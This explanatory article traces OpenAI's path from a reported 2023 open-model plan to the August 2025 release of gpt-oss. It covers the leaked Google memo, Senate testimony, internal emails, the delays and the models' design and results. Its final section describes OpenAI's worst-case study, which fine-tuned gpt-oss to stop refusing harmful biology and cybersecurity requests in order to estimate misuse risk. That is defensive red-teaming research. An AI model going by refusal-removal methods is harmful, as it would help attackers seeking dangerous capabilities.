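# The Information's May 2023 report that OpenAI planned an open-source model

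## What The Information reported in May 2023

On 15 May 2023 The Information, a subscription technology news site, reported that OpenAI was preparing to release an open-source language model. A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict which words come next. OpenAI had kept its recent GPT models, which run ChatGPT, on its own and its partner's computers and sold access to them. An open release would have let other people download a model, run it themselves and alter it. Reuters relayed the story the same day and the trade press followed, but OpenAI did not release its next open language model, gpt-oss, until August 2025.

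The article is available only to subscribers. On its public listing, The Information filed it as a briefing at 3:00 p.m. Pacific time under the headline "OpenAI Readies New Open-Source AI Model", and added in a one-line summary that the move came as open-source alternatives to ChatGPT multiplied. The other details reached the wider public through Reuters, where Rajesh (2023) wrote that The Information had learned of the plan from one unnamed person with knowledge of it, and that OpenAI was unlikely to release a model competitive with GPT. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters. Rajesh gave no release date, name or size for the model.

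The remark about GPT is the most informative detail in the story, but news outlets reported it slightly differently. Verdict, a business and technology news site, wrote that OpenAI would probably not release a model better than the one it was selling. A model that equalled GPT would fit Verdict's wording but contradict Reuters'. In both versions, OpenAI meant to keep its best work closed. It is harder to tell how far the plan had got, since "preparing" can describe a finished model awaiting launch or a project that managers have only just approved, and one anonymous source is weak evidence for either.

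### Open and closed models

A trained language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often billions of them. Training is the long and expensive process of adjusting the weights until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights and a suitable computer can run the model without asking its maker. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to change what it does. Once the weights are public, the maker cannot take them back.

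The maker of a closed model does not release its weights. People use the model through a product such as ChatGPT or through an API, a paid connection that lets software send requests to the model on the maker's computers. The maker can then watch for misuse, cut off a customer, or quickly replace the model.

The May 2023 headline probably referred to an open-weight model, though neither the public listing nor the Reuters story settles this. The Information later explained that an open-source model comes with its weights, code and training data, while an open-weight model comes with only its weights. Strictly, an open-source model also needs a licence that lets people study, change and share it. The press in 2023 usually used "open source" for almost any model with downloadable weights. When OpenAI announced its later open model, Fortune (2025) still called it open-source while telling readers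 that OpenAI would not give access to the training data.

OpenAI had released open models before. In 2019 it made the weights of the GPT-2 family available to anyone. It released GPT-3 in 2020 through an API, followed by ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Customers could use GPT-4 through a ChatGPT subscription or the API, but OpenAI did not publish the technical details of how it had built the model. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company did not distribute the weights of its most powerful models to anyone except Microsoft, its investor and technology partner, partly to protect its intellectual property. He also wrote that running the models as a service let OpenAI monitor misuse and act on it.

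Verdict reported that OpenAI had released no open-source models since 2019. This was true of its language models, but OpenAI had opened smaller models of other kinds, such as Whisper, which transcribes speech, and Jukebox, which generates music. In *Questions for the Record*, a set of written answers to senators, Altman (2023) described Jukebox's 2020 licence as open source, although it allowed only non-commercial use and so would fail the strict definition. The plan The Information described in 2023 was therefore a return to openness in language models, the one area where OpenAI had a large business to protect.

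### The spring of 2023

By May several organisations were giving away language models like those OpenAI sold. Verdict listed Databricks, a data-software company whose open model was Dolly 2.0; Stability AI, known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, which now had language models too; and LAION, a German non-profit. Meta, the owner of Facebook, gave open models their largest push, partly by accident.

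Meta launched a family of language models called LLaMA on 24 February 2023. It published the code but made researchers apply for the weights. Somebody then leaked the weights, though accounts disagree on when. The Google memo, an internal document by a Google engineer that also leaked in May 2023, includes a timeline that dates the LLaMA leak to 3 March. *‘We have no secret sauce’*, a Bloomberg story (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023), puts it in February. The March date is more reliable because the timeline lists the launch and the leak separately, whereas the Bloomberg story gives only the month, which is the same as that of the launch.

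LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights, and had no training in following instructions or holding a conversation. Volunteers and university groups added that training within weeks. According to the memo's timeline, one programmer had LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, by 12 March, though too slowly to be useful. On 13 March Stanford released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that followed instructions. Five days later another programmer got LLaMA running at a practical speed on a MacBook's ordinary processor by storing each weight in four bits. Meta's licence still barred commercial use, but that mattered less after 28 March, when the chip company Cerebras released models of the GPT-3 design that it had trained from scratch, without using LLaMA.

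### The Google memo

Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo on 4 May in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. They got it from an anonymous person on a public chat server, said they had verified it, and presented it as one employee's opinion, not Google's. The next day, Love and her colleagues at Bloomberg named the author as Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer, and reported that he had posted it on an internal Google system in early April, where staff shared it thousands of times. The published text has an entry for 15 April, so either Sernau kept adding to it or the reported posting date is slightly wrong.

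Sernau claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, business slang for whatever keeps competitors from taking a company's customers. Open models, he wrote, were doing things "with $100 and 13B params" that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion (params, or parameters, are a model's weights). He said the gap in quality was closing in weeks, and customers would not pay for a restricted model once a free one was about as good.

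His explanation rested on a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which makes fine-tuning cheap. A model keeps its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Full fine-tuning may alter every entry. LoRA leaves the original matrix W as it is and learns a correction, which it stores as the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, the correction takes 65,536 numbers, which is 256 times fewer. Sernau put the saving at up to several thousand times. He said such an update costs about $100 for the popular model sizes and takes less than a day to train. Corrections from different people, such as one for dialogue and another for reasoning, can also be added together, and their sum can express more than any one of them. So a small model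 that thousands of people keep improving might overtake a giant one that its owner has to retrain from scratch.

As evidence of quality, Sernau used a chart from the makers of Vicuna, a LLaMA variant that cost $300 to train. They had GPT-4 grade the answers of several models, with ChatGPT's score set at 100%. *Leaked Google document* (Willison, 2023), a programmer's same-day commentary, gives the scores: 68% for LLaMA with 13 billion weights, 76% for Alpaca, 92% for Vicuna and 93% for Bard, Google's own chatbot. Sernau labelled the gaps between the three open models, LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna, as two weeks and one week.

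These figures are weaker evidence than the memo suggested. Sernau himself called the grading method behind the Vicuna chart suspect. He also cited Koala, a Berkeley model that cost $100, under a heading that said real people could not tell it from ChatGPT. Users preferred Koala or had no preference in more than half of comparisons, but that count includes every tie, and users chose ChatGPT slightly more often than Koala. A bigger problem is that the $100 covered only the fine-tuning. Meta had already paid for the base model, and most of the work Sernau admired was built on it. Volunteers can keep improving models cheaply only if some rich company keeps releasing good base models or letting them leak.

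Sernau more or less saw this and drew a business lesson from it. He wrote that Meta was the clear winner because outsiders were improving its designs for free and Meta could use the improvements in its products. Google had profited in the same way from its open-source browser Chrome and phone system Android. He recommended that Google publish the weights of small versions of its models and accept some loss of control. He thought that control was largely illusory anyway, since anyone with bad intentions could already use a free model. He mentioned OpenAI briefly at the end, writing that it was making the same mistakes as Google and that open alternatives would eventually eclipse it unless it changed its stance.

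Patel and Ahmad wrote above the text of the memo that neither they nor the other researchers they had asked agreed with it. A Google spokesperson did not comment on its content. Willison was more impressed, and thought the analysis would have been worth reading even if the document had turned out to be fake.

The Information's story appeared eleven days after the memo was published, and Sernau's advice to Google looks much like what OpenAI was reportedly about to do. Later coverage linked the two, but The Information's public summary mentions only the growing number of open alternatives to ChatGPT, and Rajesh did not mention the memo. Verdict suggested that the quality of Meta's models might push Google and OpenAI to release more powerful software, but it did not attribute that idea to The Information. In an email of 1 October 2022, which Willison (2026) quotes from the court case *Musk v.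 Altman*, Altman had already told OpenAI's board of a plan to release a small language model. The memo may have added urgency, but it cannot have been the source of the plan.

### Altman before the Senate

On 16 May, the day after the story appeared, Altman testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the industry. Altman asked for regulation, and suggested in his opening statement that the government might require licences and tests for models above a threshold of capability.

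According to the U.S. Senate's official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator Kennedy asked Altman for concrete rules, and Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke licences. He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape its maker's control. He told Senator Hirono that the licensing was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, and not for what models could do at the time.

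Senator Ossoff pressed Altman on where the line should fall. Altman said the easiest measure would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, with a threshold that regulators could move as methods improved. He preferred to define the line by what a model can do, such as change people's beliefs or behaviour, or help create novel biological agents. He wanted a lighter framework for models below the line. "We don't want to stop our open-source community," he said, and he grouped individual researchers and start-ups with that community.

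Altman returned to the point when Senator Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency. According to the rush transcript (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*), he answered that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that rules should not slow down open-source efforts. He added that those efforts would still have to meet some requirements, because a smaller model can also cause great harm. Marcus agreed and also warned of regulatory capture, in which rules appear to protect the public but shut out small companies because only large ones can meet them. Stability AI, which had its own stake in the matter, sent the Senate a paper defending open models before the hearing, according to beSpacific's *Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing*.

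A small open model from OpenAI would have fallen well below the licensing threshold in this scheme. But when Senator Booker asked whether such a centralised technology could spread opportunity, Altman pointed to the API rather than to releasing weights. He argued, in substance, that thousands of businesses could build cheaply on OpenAI's models while OpenAI kept safeguards in place. He called the open-source community's work amazing. He expected only a small number of companies to make leading-edge models, which he thought had dangers but also the benefit of leaving fewer companies to watch. No senator asked about the model that The Information had described the afternoon before, and Altman did not mention it.

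## Why no open model followed in 2023 and 2024

### The 2022 plan

At least seven months before The Information's report, OpenAI's leaders wanted to release an open language model. On 1 October 2022, Altman emailed the board that the leaders had discussed open-source strategy at length and wanted to act on one part of it soon. OpenAI would build a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and release it "before Stability or someone else does". The email became public through the court case *Musk v. Altman*. The fullest text is in *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), an issue of Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that reprints company emails from public records.

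Altman's main reason was competition. He wrote that a release would discourage others from releasing models of similar power and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". He did not explain how, but he probably reasoned that a start-up cannot easily raise millions of dollars to build something the market leader gives away. He also told the board that OpenAI believed it could make a more aligned model (one that behaves more as people intend) than others would release. He added that, more than two years after GPT-3, such a model did not present "much real risk". He closed by asking for objections, and Internal Tech Emails prints no reply.

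OpenAI was offering to give away old technology. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes a deposition in which Helen Toner, then a board member, said that the board saw a demonstration of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. OpenAI would still have had to train a much smaller model that performed as well as GPT-3, because GPT-3 itself could not run on a home computer. Its 175 billion weights fill about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the best consumer graphics cards of 2022 had 24 gigabytes of memory.

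The worry about Stability AI had some basis. Raza Habib announced in an undated post, *Humanloop partners with Stability AI to build the first open-source InstructGPT*, that his London start-up Humanloop would help a group called CarperAI build an open model with 70 billion weights. CarperAI would train it from scratch on Stability's supercomputer and then refine it with human feedback, as OpenAI had done to turn GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT. Altman did not name the Stability model he had in mind, so it may have been a different one.

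Text messages from 2022, which Heath also reproduces, show that OpenAI's leaders disagreed about how hard to push. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, feared that OpenAI was treating open source as a "side show" and "def not going far enough to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, thought OpenAI was missing a chance to set standards for a fast-growing group of developers. She wanted to get OpenAI's technology to as many people as possible, and expected this to help the company keep its lead and reduce competition. But she did not want OpenAI to rush something out within a couple of weeks, no matter what, just because Stability was about to open a similar model. She wrote that this was "not in line at all with my motivations".

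Sutskever and Murati did not name the model they were discussing in these messages or say that it was a language model. The messages are therefore good evidence of how OpenAI's leaders thought about open source, but weaker evidence about the plan in Altman's email.

The documents also don't show that the 2022 plan and the model in the May 2023 report were the same project. They could have been, since a GPT-3-class model would have been "new", as in The Information's headline, and too weak to compete with GPT-4, as Reuters' version of the story implied. But the public accounts of the May report give no size, name or starting date that would tie the model to the email. OpenAI could have dropped the first project and begun another, especially since it launched ChatGPT in between.

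### From GPT-3 to G3PO

OpenAI's public statements in early 2023 gave little hint of an open release. On 16 March, two days after GPT-4 came out, The Information (2023) ran a briefing headlined "OpenAI Co-Founder: 'We Were Wrong' to Share Research". The co-founder was Sutskever, whose tone had changed since the 2022 messages. His view may not have changed, since a company can give away an old capability to hurt a smaller rival and still keep its newest methods secret.

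The best account of the plan after the May report is Habib (2023), *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman*. Habib attended a private meeting in London later that month, where Altman talked with about 20 developers and start-up founders. According to Habib, Altman spoke in favor of open source and said OpenAI was "considering" an open release of GPT-3. OpenAI had held off partly because Altman doubted that many people or companies could run a model that large and serve it to users.

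Habib's page on the Humanloop site now has only the post's opening paragraph and a notice that the rest "has been removed at the request of OpenAI", but readers had already saved copies. The request suggests that OpenAI disliked the publicity, but we can't tell from it whether Habib got anything wrong. Neither he nor OpenAI immediately answered Fortune's questions.

Most people learned of the meeting from Kahn (2023), in *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout*, and his version is firmer than Habib's in two places. Kahn wrote that Altman had confirmed The Information's report, but the saved post does not mention The Information. Kahn also gave the doubt about hosting as the only reason for the delay, while Habib had called it part of the reason. Habib's wording also fits the May report poorly. His "considering" is much weaker than the report's "preparing", and GPT-3 was three years old,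 while the report described a new model. Altman may have been describing a different option from the one The Information's source had in mind.

On 18 July Meta released Llama 2, the successor to the LLaMA models whose weights had leaked that spring. This time the weights were free for commercial use. In *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*, Confino (2023) contrasted Meta's choice with OpenAI's retreat from open source. The headline's explanation for that retreat was "just not wise".

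Later that month The Information reported that OpenAI's open model was named G3PO. The trade site Voicebot summarised the report in *OpenAI Steps Up Work on ‘G3PO’ Open-Source LLM to Compete with Meta* (2023). According to that summary, OpenAI had been working on G3PO for a while, had set no public release date, and was worried that developers would flock to Meta's models. Voicebot treated G3PO as the model from the spring reports. That is the most natural reading, though Voicebot's only evidence for it was the timing.

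Llama 2 also raised the standard for open models. The Copilot's *Zuck's Cold & Calculated Move Shakes OpenAI!*, a newsletter of 27 July, compared scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Llama 2 scored 68.9, compared with 70.0 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, and about 44 for the original GPT-3. The model that Altman proposed in October 2022 would have impressed developers at the time, but ten months later they would have had little reason to download it. OpenAI never announced a model called G3PO.

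### Explanations for the delay

The court documents explain why OpenAI wanted an open model in 2022 but not why it did not release one. The evidence on the delay comes from Altman's remarks, press reports citing unnamed people, and guesses by outsiders.

The best-supported explanation is that OpenAI was busy with other work. Altman told the London meeting that OpenAI was extremely short of GPUs, the chips that train and run language models, and that the shortage was delaying many of its short-term plans. According to Habib, customers complained most about the speed and reliability of the API. The shortage also limited fine-tuning, because OpenAI did not yet use efficient methods such as LoRA. Altman's plans for 2023 were a cheaper and faster GPT-4, longer inputs, fine-tuning for the latest models and an API that remembers earlier conversation. They did not include an open model. This omission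 is weak evidence by itself, because the plans were a roadmap for the API, but it fits with reports from July. Voicebot listed OpenAI's other commitments as a new safety team, journalism projects, custom instructions for ChatGPT and a planned app store. The Copilot repeated a rumour that such projects were delaying G3PO.

The chip shortage explains why OpenAI didn't train a new small model better than it explains why OpenAI didn't release GPT-3. Training even a small model takes a lot of computing power, and OpenAI had none to spare. But publishing GPT-3's weights would have taken almost no computing power, and might even have moved some customers onto other people's machines. If OpenAI was seriously considering releasing GPT-3 in May 2023, something besides chips held it back.

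Altman's doubt about hosting may have been sincere, but it cannot explain two years without a release. The doubt is OpenAI's own account, reported second hand through Habib. It was reasonable for GPT-3, since a machine that could hold 350 gigabytes of weights in fast memory was far beyond most individuals and small firms. But in 2022 Altman had proposed a model for consumer hardware, which would have avoided the problem. Some companies also thought they could host models themselves. *OpenAI's rivals can give customers something it can't* (Albergotti, 2023) reported that customers had asked to run OpenAI's models on their own servers or on clouds other than Microsoft's, and that OpenAI had no immediate plans to let them.

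Safety concerns explain little of the delay in 2023. Altman had told the board that a GPT-3-class model carried little real risk, and he told the developers in London that existing models were not dangerous and that regulating or banning them would be a big mistake. By late 2024 OpenAI was giving safety more prominence. In *Reddit AMA with Sam Altman, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan, and Mark Chen*, a summary of a question session posted on its own forum, OpenAI said it hoped to open-source more in future but was concentrating on APIs and services, which it presented as the way to meet safety requirements. The change may reflect the rising standard for open models. By 2024 a model had to be far more capable than GPT-3 for developers to welcome its release, and Altman's earlier reassurances did not cover a model like that.

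OpenAI has also said that it feared helping its rivals. Goldman (2025), in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*, wrote that one reason OpenAI had previously given was that Chinese firms would try to use its technology to improve their own models. The only dated statement she quotes is from January 2025, when OpenAI said it was working with the US government to protect "the most capable models" from adversaries and competitors. That statement is late to explain a delay that began in 2023, and it does not address small or old models. In May 2026, a lawyer for OpenAI made a broader argument in her closing to the jury in *Musk v. Altman*. KTVU's *Live updates* paraphrased her as saying that OpenAI had moved away from open source to avoid speeding up its competitors' progress.

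In October 2022 Altman had argued nearly the opposite, that a release would hold competitors back. Both claims can be true of different models. Releasing a model as capable as GPT-3 would mainly have hurt start-ups trying to reach that level, whereas releasing one as capable as GPT-4 would have helped every company behind OpenAI, including Google and Chinese firms. So the fear of helping rivals is a good reason to keep the best model closed, but a weak reason to withhold the modest model Altman had proposed.

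Outsiders have mostly suspected that OpenAI was protecting its revenue. In April 2025, writing about an open model that OpenAI had yet to release, Goldman stated as a commercial fact that the company could not release one that competed with its paid models. Naveen Rao, a vice-president at Databricks, told her he therefore expected a model that was big but not too big. These remarks are inferences about OpenAI's incentives, not first-hand accounts of 2023.

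The circumstances support it. Musk's lawyers, in a filing that Heath quotes, wrote that Microsoft had told Altman that OpenAI needed to generate $100 million in revenue to secure its next $10 billion. They added that after ChatGPT's launch Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, urged Altman to release a paid version. Opposing lawyers select their facts, but nobody disputes that OpenAI became much more commercial that winter. In October 2022 a free GPT-3-class model would have cost OpenAI little. By the following summer an open model had to beat Llama 2 to attract much interest, and Llama 2 was already close to GPT-3.5, which OpenAI was selling through its API. That left very little room for an open model that could attract interest without taking customers away. No published document shows that OpenAI's leaders reasoned this way about G3PO, but it would explain why a plan that looked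 easy in 2022 became unattractive within a year.

### Microsoft's rights

Microsoft had contractual rights over OpenAI's models that could have complicated an open release. According to the filing by Musk's lawyers, Microsoft licensed a single model in 2019 and in March 2021 gained the right to commercialise any model that OpenAI developed during the agreement, except artificial general intelligence. The 2023 agreement extended this right to all of OpenAI's intellectual property, with the same exception, and split revenue 80–20 between the companies. Nadella testified about the three deals in May 2026. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman day 9* (2026), they gave Microsoft an "exclusive" licence to develop commercial products from OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI kept the right to do so too.

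An open licence that allows commercial use gives everyone that right, so it appears to conflict with an exclusive licence. It would also have ended Microsoft's position as the only cloud company offering OpenAI's models. One of Albergotti's sources said in July 2023 that Microsoft would not allow the models on other clouds, but nobody can enforce that restriction once the weights are public. When OpenAI announced new terms with Microsoft in October 2025, it wrote that it was "now able to release open weight models" that met certain capability criteria, which implies that the old terms had somehow restricted such releases.

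There is as much evidence against the view that Microsoft stood in the way. OpenAI released the weights of Whisper, its speech model, in September 2022, when Microsoft already had the broad rights of 2021. Altman did not mention Microsoft in the email to the board a few days later. Microsoft was willing to let customers run OpenAI's models on their own servers, according to the same source of Albergotti's, but OpenAI had no plans to offer this. Microsoft also helped Meta distribute Llama 2, so it had no general objection to open models. And OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, two months before the new terms, so the old terms cannot have ruled out an open model entirely. Warren (2025), in *OpenAI’s open language model is imminent*, expected that release to strain relations between the companies because other cloud providers would offer the model too, but he did not report that Microsoft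 had tried to stop it.

No source shows that Microsoft blocked or delayed an open model in 2023 or 2024. OpenAI may have needed Microsoft's consent, or may have preferred not to ask while it depended on Microsoft for money and computing power. Only the full contracts, or testimony on this point, could settle the question.

### Altman's answer on Reddit

Altman returned to the subject on 31 January 2025, in a public question session on Reddit. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled some of OpenAI's best. According to VICE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says they've been on the wrong side*, a user asked whether OpenAI would consider releasing some model weights and publishing some research. Altman replied, in an answer Willison reproduces, that OpenAI was discussing it. He personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed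 a different open-source strategy, but he added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was "not our current highest priority".

Many headlines used only the first part of Altman's answer. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025), an agency story, opened with it and treated it as a remark about openness in general. The rest of the answer better explains the delay. Altman admitted that colleagues still opposed a change of strategy, without naming them or giving their reasons, and that even he did not put an open release first. He had written to the board 28 months earlier about doing one "soon".

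## How OpenAI came to release gpt-oss in August 2025

### DeepSeek's R1 and the announcement

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, eleven days before Altman's answer on Reddit. R1 was a reasoning model, so it wrote out a long chain of working before answering, which helps most with mathematics and programming. OpenAI had been selling its own reasoning models since the previous autumn. DeepSeek's licence allowed commercial use. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, wrote that R1 shook the industry by reasoning well at a much lower cost, and that other Chinese open models followed, such as Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi.

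On 18 February Altman ran a poll on X offering two choices for OpenAI's next open project, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman all but announces return to open source* (2025). One was a fairly small model that would still need GPUs and would be about as good as o3-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model at the time. The other was the best model OpenAI could make for a phone. The o3-mini option was leading with about 12 hours left.

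Altman announced the model on 31 March. *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* (Singh, 2025) reported that it would be OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2 and would be able to reason. Altman said that OpenAI still had decisions to make. It would hold events for developers in San Francisco, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, to hear what they wanted and later to let them try prototypes.

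Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, gave the business reasons in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced the next day. He said start-ups and developers had told OpenAI that they wanted to fine-tune models for specialized tasks, control how quickly they respond, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data.

OpenAI later told reporters that the release was a proactive effort to give users what they wanted. Goldman thought it was clearly also a response to open competitors, and heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* named competition from China as the apparent motive. The timing supports them. Customers had already been asking for on-premises use in 2023, so much of the demand Lightcap described was old. By early 2025, however, a rival was meeting that demand with a free, high-quality model.

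### Two postponements

OpenAI first planned to release the model by the end of June. That month Altman put it off until later in the summer because the researchers had made "unexpected and quite amazing" progress that needed more time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*.

On 11 July, Altman again postponed the launch, which was due the following week, and gave no new date. He said OpenAI had to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas". Once weights are out, he explained, "they can't be pulled back", as quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, called the model phenomenal but said the standard for an open release was high. "This one can't be deprecated," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*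 (2025). Deprecating a model means retiring it from service, as OpenAI regularly does with the models in its API.

The safety explanation is easier to check than the one from June, because OpenAI published its tests when it released the model 25 days later. The tests were extensive, and OpenAI expanded them partway through. It is less clear whether the extra weeks changed the model.

### What OpenAI released

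On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Both are text-only, and users can set how long the models reason before answering.

Both gpt-oss models use a mixture-of-experts design. An ordinary language model uses nearly all its weights to process each token (a word or a piece of one). A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into blocks called experts and uses only a few of them at a time. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers with 128 experts in each. In every layer, a small component called a router scores the experts for the current token. The four highest-scoring experts process the token, and the layer combines their results, counting those with higher scores more heavily. The model therefore uses only about 4% of its weights per token, which makes it much faster than an ordinary model of the same size.

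| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Active weights per token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Experts per layer | 128 (4 active) | 32 (4 active) |
| Memory needed | 80 GB | 16 GB |

These figures come from two 2025 OpenAI publications, *Introducing gpt-oss* and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, a technical description of the models. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time, or about six weeks on 2,000 chips.

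The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell the models if they keep the licence and copyright notices. OpenAI also published the chat format, the program that splits text into tokens, and sample code for running the models. It did not publish training data or training code, and it described its training methods only in outline, so people still argue over whether gpt-oss is open source.

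The model card briefly describes the router, and the larger model activates 4 of its 128 experts. Goldman wrote incorrectly that the card did not describe the router and that 12 of 64 experts were active. But her broader point, that OpenAI gave away little of its secret knowledge, is sound. Dylan Patel, whose newsletter had published the Google memo, observed before the release that OpenAI had designed the model using only publicly known components. Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told Goldman that this was the best OpenAI could do if it wanted to be useful to the public without risking its main business.

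The launch partners included Microsoft's cloud service Azure and its competitor Amazon Web Services. Microsoft also prepared a version of the smaller model for Windows computers, so it helped distribute a model that its cloud rivals could also offer.

### How the larger model fits on one chip

The mixture-of-experts design saves computing time but not memory. The router may send the next token to any expert, so all 117 billion weights have to be in memory. At the usual 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, gpt-oss-120b would fill about 234 gigabytes and need at least three 80 GB chips.

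OpenAI saved space by storing the experts' weights in a more compact format called MXFP4. Each weight gets 4 bits, which can represent only 16 different values. To make up for this, every group of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scaling factor that fits those values to the group. The average is 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per weight. The experts account for about 114.7 billion weights, and the other 2.1 billion stay at 16 bits:

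- Experts: 114.7 billion × 4.25 ÷ 8 ≈ 60.9 GB
- Everything else: 2.1 billion × 16 ÷ 8 ≈ 4.2 GB
- Total: about 65 GB

This matches the size of the file OpenAI published, and it leaves about 15 GB for the text the model is working on. Rounding weights this coarsely can make a model less accurate. OpenAI reduced this loss by applying the format during the last stage of training, so that the model could adapt to it. Outside users have confirmed that the model fits. *RealFin* (2026), a paper about a test of financial reasoning, describes running it on a single 80 GB H100. Such a chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, so the larger model suits companies and universities better than hobbyists. The smaller one takes up about 14 GB and can run on a good laptop.

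### Results in August 2025

OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with its own paid models. It reported that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, came close to o4-mini, the small reasoning model it was then selling, and that the smaller one performed about as well as the older o3-mini. At the highest reasoning setting and without tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 92.5% on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, and 80.1% on GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions. The smaller model was almost as good at the mathematics (91.7%) but worse at the science (71.5%), which depends more on stored knowledge.

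Knowledge was the weak point of both models. The table gives OpenAI's results for exam questions in 14 languages (MMMLU), short factual questions (SimpleQA) and facts about people (PersonQA). OpenAI did not report o3-mini's scores on the two factual tests.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU, correct | 81.3% | 75.7% | 80.7% | 85.2% |
| SimpleQA, correct | 16.8% | 6.7% | – | 23.4% |
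| SimpleQA, wrong | 78.2% | 91.4% | – | 75.0% |
| PersonQA, correct | 29.8% | 15.5% | – | 35.6% |
| PersonQA, wrong | 49.1% | 53.2% | – | 36.1% |

The larger model answered 95% of the questions on SimpleQA and got most of those wrong. OpenAI said it expected this of smaller models and that web search reduces such errors. But a company that runs gpt-oss offline to protect its data can't use web search, and would have to connect the model to its own documents instead.

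At the launch, OpenAI declined to compare the models' general abilities with those of Chinese open models. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025), an early outside comparison, found that a 70-billion-weight model from the DeepSeek-R1 family scored 88% on mathematical word problems, against 68% for gpt-oss-120b and 71% for gpt-oss-20b. These scores are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own results, because a model that can solve most of a hard mathematics competition should not fail a third of ordinary word problems. The evaluators may have used settings that limited the models' reasoning. OpenAI had warned that the models work properly only with their own chat format.

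All these results date from August 2025, and open models have improved greatly since. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI*, published in September 2026, puts open models about four months behind the best closed ones on average. Many of the leading open models are Chinese and very large. According to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*, Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. The best models that fit on a single chip trail much further behind, by 23 points on the index Mozilla used.

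### The worst-case study

Once people have downloaded a model, OpenAI cannot stop them from misusing it, and they can fine-tune it until it no longer refuses harmful requests. How often the released version refuses is therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do with it.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tried to measure the danger more directly in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They imagined an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They made private versions of gpt-oss-120b that did not refuse harmful requests, and trained them to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They tested whether these versions reached "High" capability under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which in biology means giving a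 novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat.

OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below that level. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and did worse on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The cybersecurity version also scored below o3, and no model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

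Wallace and colleagues also compared the biology version with three Chinese open models: Kimi K2, Qwen 3 Thinking and R1-0528, an update of DeepSeek's R1. It was generally the strongest of the four, though on most tests another model scored nearly as well. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological risk from open models but would not substantially advance what such models could do.

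The claim that gpt-oss added little would have been weaker if OpenAI had done the comparison earlier. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that ran its own tests, found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 overall and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's analysis, but OpenAI added them to its own and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

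The researchers did not give the rival models the same extra training. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, since an attacker could improve the rivals too. The finding about absolute risk is less certain because, as Wallace and colleagues admitted, their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. They also found that removing much of the biology data before training had made little difference. gpt-oss was trained on about half as much of this data as o4-mini but did about as well on biology tests.

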